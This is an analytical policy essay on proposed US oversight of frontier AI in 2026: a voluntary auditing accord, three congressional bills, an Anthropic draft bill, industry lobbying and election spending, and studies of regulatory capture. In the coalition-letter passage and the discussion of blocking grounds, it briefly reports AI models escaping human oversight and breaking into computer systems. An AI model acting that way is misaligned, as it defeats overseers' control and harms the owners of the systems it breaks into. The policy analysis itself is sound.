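The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

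Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a technology that few people know how to audit. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards, so an auditor who started on January 2 might have nothing to check the company against. The early deadline may still be useful if auditors help write the standards, but then they would later be judging their own work.

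Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Boeing did with its designees. The auditors will be outsiders, which should help. But Zuckerberg described them as reporting to the companies' boards, whereas the designees worked under a regulator that could revoke their powers. An auditor who found a serious danger and failed to persuade the board would need to know whether they were required to tell the government or forbidden by contract from doing so.

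The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and handle their funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, much as the patent office assigns applications to examiners, tough evaluators would not have to fear losing clients.

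Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), was prompted partly by incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight and broken into computer systems. The groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition included Consumer Reports and Common Cause as well as AI-focused organizations.

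These groups worry that review will be too lenient, while the Cato Institute worries that it will restrict companies arbitrarily, and both can be right. The accord has no penalties for a company that misses a deadline, but the government has shown that it can take a company's product off the market in a day. A company therefore risks much more by annoying the White House than by breaking a particular promise. That gives it more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to hire a demanding auditor.

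The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did so without changing the text, companies would be legally required to undergo audits but not to pass them.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals to establish federal review in law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a revised version of the FRONTIER Act.

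All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table compares them with current practice and with a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

| | Who tests the models | What the government can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Federal officials, if the company agrees | Make private requests or use powers such as export controls |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval that each release would need |
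| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom the companies may pay | Block a model only for a few imminent and severe risks |

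Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the MONITOR Act as a full licensing system. A shortage of reviewers would therefore tend to cause delays under MONITOR but let dangerous models through under FRONTIER, where officials would have to decide to step in. The bill also seems to fall short of what the advocacy groups asked for in September, since the government would not set binding standards.

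FRONTIER has changed a lot since the summer. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bill on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after a broader discussion draft (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The July bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it set higher tiers for developers that spent more on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). The tiers would spare small companies some of the burden that China's uniform rules impose. Computing power is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger, because a developer with better methods could train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

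#### Paying the testers

The SAFE AI Act would address the problem of paid testers most directly, because its evaluators would work for the government. They would test models before release and before internal use, which China's rules exempt. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its views, as Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests, so the government would probably need to rotate them.

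MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on private organizations, whose independence will depend heavily on who selects and pays them. Anthropic's draft would let a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator might still write one in the hope of being hired again. An evaluator with five clients that each pay the same amount would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and could lose more if the others took the departure as a warning.

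Private testing also requires an industry that barely exists. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should do the testing at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. Even then, it thinks the government should approve the private evaluators and keep its own power to act. Starting with government testers would also give officials experience they could use to judge private evaluators.

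#### Grounds for blocking a model

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The July version of FRONTIER used the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but required the risk to be "foreseeable and material" rather than imminent (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

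The word "imminent" could decide many cases. Suppose a model can give a novice usable instructions for making a dangerous virus, but nobody is known to be trying. The risk is material, but a company's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent until somebody starts. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and says it arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's spokesperson called its proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

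A company whose models the government had removed on verbal evidence understandably wants narrow, written grounds, which would also protect its rivals. In one respect, the draft would improve on aircraft certification as it worked before the 737 MAX crashes, because an evaluator who found one of the listed imminent risks would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. But Boeing's designees would probably not have called a single faulty sensor an imminent risk, so a duty to report serious doubts would catch more problems.

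The SAFE AI Act includes emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Nuclear regulators had the power to close an unsafe plant and used it once in 28 years, so officials might hesitate to use a similar power on a model that millions of people relied on. But the bill would also require models to meet standards set by the government, and it would allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require meaningful human oversight of AI development.

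Hashim and colleagues report that the bill's emergency powers would apply almost immediately but that most other measures would wait 18 months. If the bill became law at the end of January 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until the end of July 2028. By comparison, the whole sequence from the executive order to the auditors' deadline will have taken seven months. During the wait, the government would have a new legal power to halt models but not the standards and evaluators meant to guide it, roughly the situation Anthropic faced in June 2026.

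#### Limits on the government

All three bills would put the regulator in the department that imposed the controls on Fable, under a secretary the president can dismiss. A law would give the president's critics a standard for judging decisions, but it would also give the president clearer power to block models. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, require the government to disclose them, let companies challenge them in court and perhaps give itself the power to overrule them. The Cato Institute asks for published reasons, a chance to appeal and rules that apply only to significant risks. The two think tanks rarely agree on regulation, so their agreement on public reasons and appeals deserves some weight.

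Jacobs and her colleagues promise due process in the SAFE AI Act and describe the act as a minimum that states could exceed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the broader draft behind the original FRONTIER Act would have overridden them for three years. State rules could protect the public if federal officials were lenient with a favored company. They would not help a company that federal officials had treated unfairly, because no state can lift a federal restriction.

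Democrats will control Congress from January, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Any of the bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If Trump signed, his administration would lose its current ability to delay a model without publishing a standard, producing a report or answering an appeal.

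## The influence of AI companies and the pressures against it

The companies that an AI approval body would oversee already spend heavily to influence the people who would design it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

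The newer companies account for much of the growth in lobbying spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Anthropic alone now spends more on lobbying than Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

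These sums are tiny for the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. If a new approval rule threatened even 1% of that value, each could lose about $10 billion, more than 300 times what all three companies together would spend on lobbying in a year at the latest rate. So their current spending is a poor guide to what they would spend once an agency could refuse their products.

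Anthropic pays to promote stronger AI rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, wasn't quite right when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But the companies' lobbying cancels out only on the points they disagree about. If they all wanted to choose their own evaluators, for instance, no company's lobbyists would argue against it.

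### The 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House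 and Senate seats.

The biggest fight was a Democratic House primary in New York in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had helped write the state's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted weaker rules. Other legislators could conclude that writing an AI law attracts heavy spending against them, or that it attracts even more spending in their support.

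The networks became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost.

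Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to AI data centers helped shape key races. But Democrats won control of Congress, and many of the losing Republicans whom AI companies had backed might have lost even without that backing. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Political groups can keep their influence after losing elections. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that these defeats have reduced that fear. But a donation to a candidate who was certain to win can still earn the gratitude of a lawmaker who will vote on AI bills. Leading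 the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, and it still has more than $20 million.

### Access and expertise

AI policy experts tend to worry more about companies' influence over which problems officials consider than about donations and lobbying, which are easy to count. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews that the lead author conducted in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence as important.

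| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through universities and researchers | 10 |
| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
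| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Companies set the agenda partly by arguing that regulation would let China win the AI race. They also publish their own safety policies, which officials may treat as the starting point for rules. Companies also control what information they share. For example, one expert pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

The counts measure what a small group of experts noticed in early 2024, not how much each channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time. The group also gave 14 different answers about what AI regulation should achieve, which makes it hard to say when a policy has departed from the public interest.

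Companies have real knowledge, so officials can't simply stop listening to them. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime experts, who offered "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. An approval body without its own experts would struggle to separate the two.

The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some did not consider it a major problem yet. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most experts either depended on the industry or might later seek a job in it. Another predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because those people would have valuable contacts.

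A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The second seat may have had nothing to do with the aide, but such contacts can give a company access even if nobody offers a favor.

Companies could also gain influence when people move into government. One interviewee said that some government jobs have no public funding and that companies can help pay for them. The former congressional staffer thought that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. This could be because experts recognize unworkable ideas or because they share the industry's outlook, and probably both happen.

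### Counting influence

Two larger studies have tried to measure influence from documents. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms that they say enable capture, from bribery and lobbying to exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common claim used to justify them, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

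The way the researchers chose the articles affected the results. They took 25 from a collection they had built about capture and the other 75 from Reuters coverage of major AI policy events. They found lobbying in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Two people coded each article. Before discussion, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled most differences by discussion, but other researchers might well have settled them differently.

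The list also includes much that Carpenter and Moss would not accept as proof of capture. For example, a company that breaks a privacy law is defying a regulator that may be willing to punish it, and a company that complains about red tape may be right. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether these mechanisms changed any rules. Their list is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for than as evidence of capture.

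In theory, companies could overwhelm an agency with technical evidence that nobody else has the resources to check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 formal comments that people and organizations sent to federal agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. They found little sign that companies were overwhelming agencies in this way through comments alone.

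Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses and over three times as many legal sources, so companies may leave some of the detailed work to them.

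Citations are an imperfect measure of information, though. A comment describing a developer's own unpublished tests might contain no citations and still give the agency more information than a long list of articles. The study also doesn't show which comments changed an agency's decision. Its main implication is that companies probably have more influence through meetings and lobbying, which are hardest for outsiders to observe, than through the public record.

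### Influence on a law already passed

Companies tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act before it became law in 2024. According to Wei and colleagues, they sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, so that fewer models would count as advanced. In 2023, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. Lobbying continued after the act became law because it left many details to be decided later.

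Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of the technology industry. He then helped found the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from some of the EU AI Act's requirements. He may have sincerely changed his mind, or may have wanted France to have a successful AI company, as many French officials did.

After the act passed, companies took part in drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models, which they can follow to show that they comply with the act. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional.

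The EU has also postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due to apply from August 2026. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. One European expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues had suspected that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work on standards. If so, those companies may have helped create the reason for the delay.

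The EU case comes closer than most to meeting the test for capture, because critics can compare what happened to the code with a public standard in the act, "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". But the same sentence of the act also includes the aim of promoting the use of AI, so companies can argue that simpler rules serve the act's purpose too.

European governments also have their own reasons to loosen the rules. Their leaders want European companies that can compete with American ones, and German officials have discussed keeping the country attractive to technology firms. The changes alone therefore can't show how much lobbying mattered.

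The Commission's AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months, since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it will be strict. In the United States too, passing a law would move the argument to drafting committees and standards bodies, where companies have far more experts than voters do. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, most measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would give companies plenty of time to influence the details.

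### Public opinion and other pressures

The public is much less friendly to AI than its elected leaders are. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

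Data centers avoid the problem Stigler identified because they concentrate the burdens of AI on people who live near each other. Residents who worry about noise or electricity bills can find out who is responsible and organize against a project. It is less clear that they will organize over how the government tests a model. A politician might satisfy them by blocking construction while leaving model reviews as weak as before.

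The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has recently sent subpoenas to AI companies. CBS News reports that the agency is investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI broke the law and has asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC is using powers it already has, so it can act while Congress debates a new regulator. The inquiry covers companies on both sides of the election fight, which suggests political spending hasn't protected either of them from investigation.

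But *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the FTC, now allows the president to dismiss its commissioners at will. Companies may therefore treat the inquiry as another reason to stay on good terms with the White House. An investigation that looks like independent pressure on the industry could become a means of selective enforcement, depending on which cases the commissioners pursue.

AI companies can also put pressure on each other. In Leaver's model, officials favor a firm because it keeps quiet about mistakes that benefit it. A rival has the expertise to find those mistakes and a motive to publicize them. If an approval body let one developer release a model with a serious flaw, that developer's competitors might report the flaw within days. But they might hold back if they expected the body to respond by applying a tougher standard to their next model too.

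### Would anyone notice a delay?

The Friedmans expected regulators to be too cautious because patients rarely know about the drugs they are missing. More than a billion people use AI, and many follow the release of new models closely. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, Altman told customers that the government had asked for it. A large developer can also hire lobbyists and run advertisements against a delay, and its customers may believe its complaints.

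But users notice only some of the losses. They can see that a model is late, but they don't know whether it would have helped a chemist find a new drug a month sooner. If a startup gives up because it can't afford the tests, hardly anyone will know what it would have made. People also have older models in the meantime, so a delay may not make them very angry.

Public fear of AI could offset the pressure that visible delays put on officials to be lenient. The cautious official in the earlier examples, who weights harm at a = 1 and lost benefits at b = 0.2, approves products with up to a 2% chance of harm. If complaints from developers and users tripled b to 0.6, the limit would rise to 5.7%. If fear of AI also doubled a, the limit would be 2.9%, far below the 9.1% that would be best for the public.

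Fear of AI makes officials more cautious only about harm that the public would blame on the approval body. They could therefore be very careful about hacking and fairly relaxed about harm that is harder to trace, such as fraud, even though the same companies would complain about delays in both cases.

### Forecasts

People who expect an AI regulator to be stifling emphasize the experiments it would prevent. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking the government first. On this view, requiring permission stops experiments before anyone can learn how useful they would have been.

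Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies, and that they could press a central regulator to protect them. He thinks this danger is at least as important as capture by AI companies, because technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

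When Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review, a radiologists' society objected. The society may well have been right about the risk to patients, but its members also compete with the software, which may have influenced its objection. A regulator for general-purpose AI would hear from many more such professions. Their members might not all object, though, because many of them use AI and benefit from it.

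Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more worried about weak rules or none. They feared that companies would win exemptions or persuade governments to rely on self-regulation. One expert expected lax enforcement because officials had let technology companies break older laws for years. For example, Facebook had allowed advertisers to target housing ads by race, and the expert said regulators had lacked the understanding and staff to stop such practices.

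The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, also attributes weak policy to industry influence. According to Birhane and colleagues, a coalition that published an alternative to the White House's AI plan described the official one as "written by Big Tech interests". Industry influence is hard to accept as a complete explanation given the administration's actions against Anthropic, but those actions don't refute it, because a government can adopt the policies that most companies want and still punish one of them.

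Another fear is that strict regulation will protect the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that hasty AI laws invite capture because lawmakers depend on dominant companies for expertise. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one thought regulatory barriers would hardly matter when training a model costs $1 billion.

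That argument is persuasive for companies that train frontier models from scratch. Suppose an approval costs $20 million. It would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. But if a company that adapted an existing model for $5 million also needed approval, its costs would rise fivefold. Whether the rules protect large companies therefore depends mainly on which products need approval.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval suits frontier AI, at least in a simple form. A drug is a fixed product with one manufacturer, while developers keep updating AI models and other companies build products on top of them. An agency might test a model carefully and still miss a danger that appears only when someone connects the model to other software. It might also refuse a model because of a danger that the developer's customers could easily have controlled. Even impartial officials could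 therefore be too lenient or too cautious. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments first improve the tests and learn from other kinds of AI regulation.
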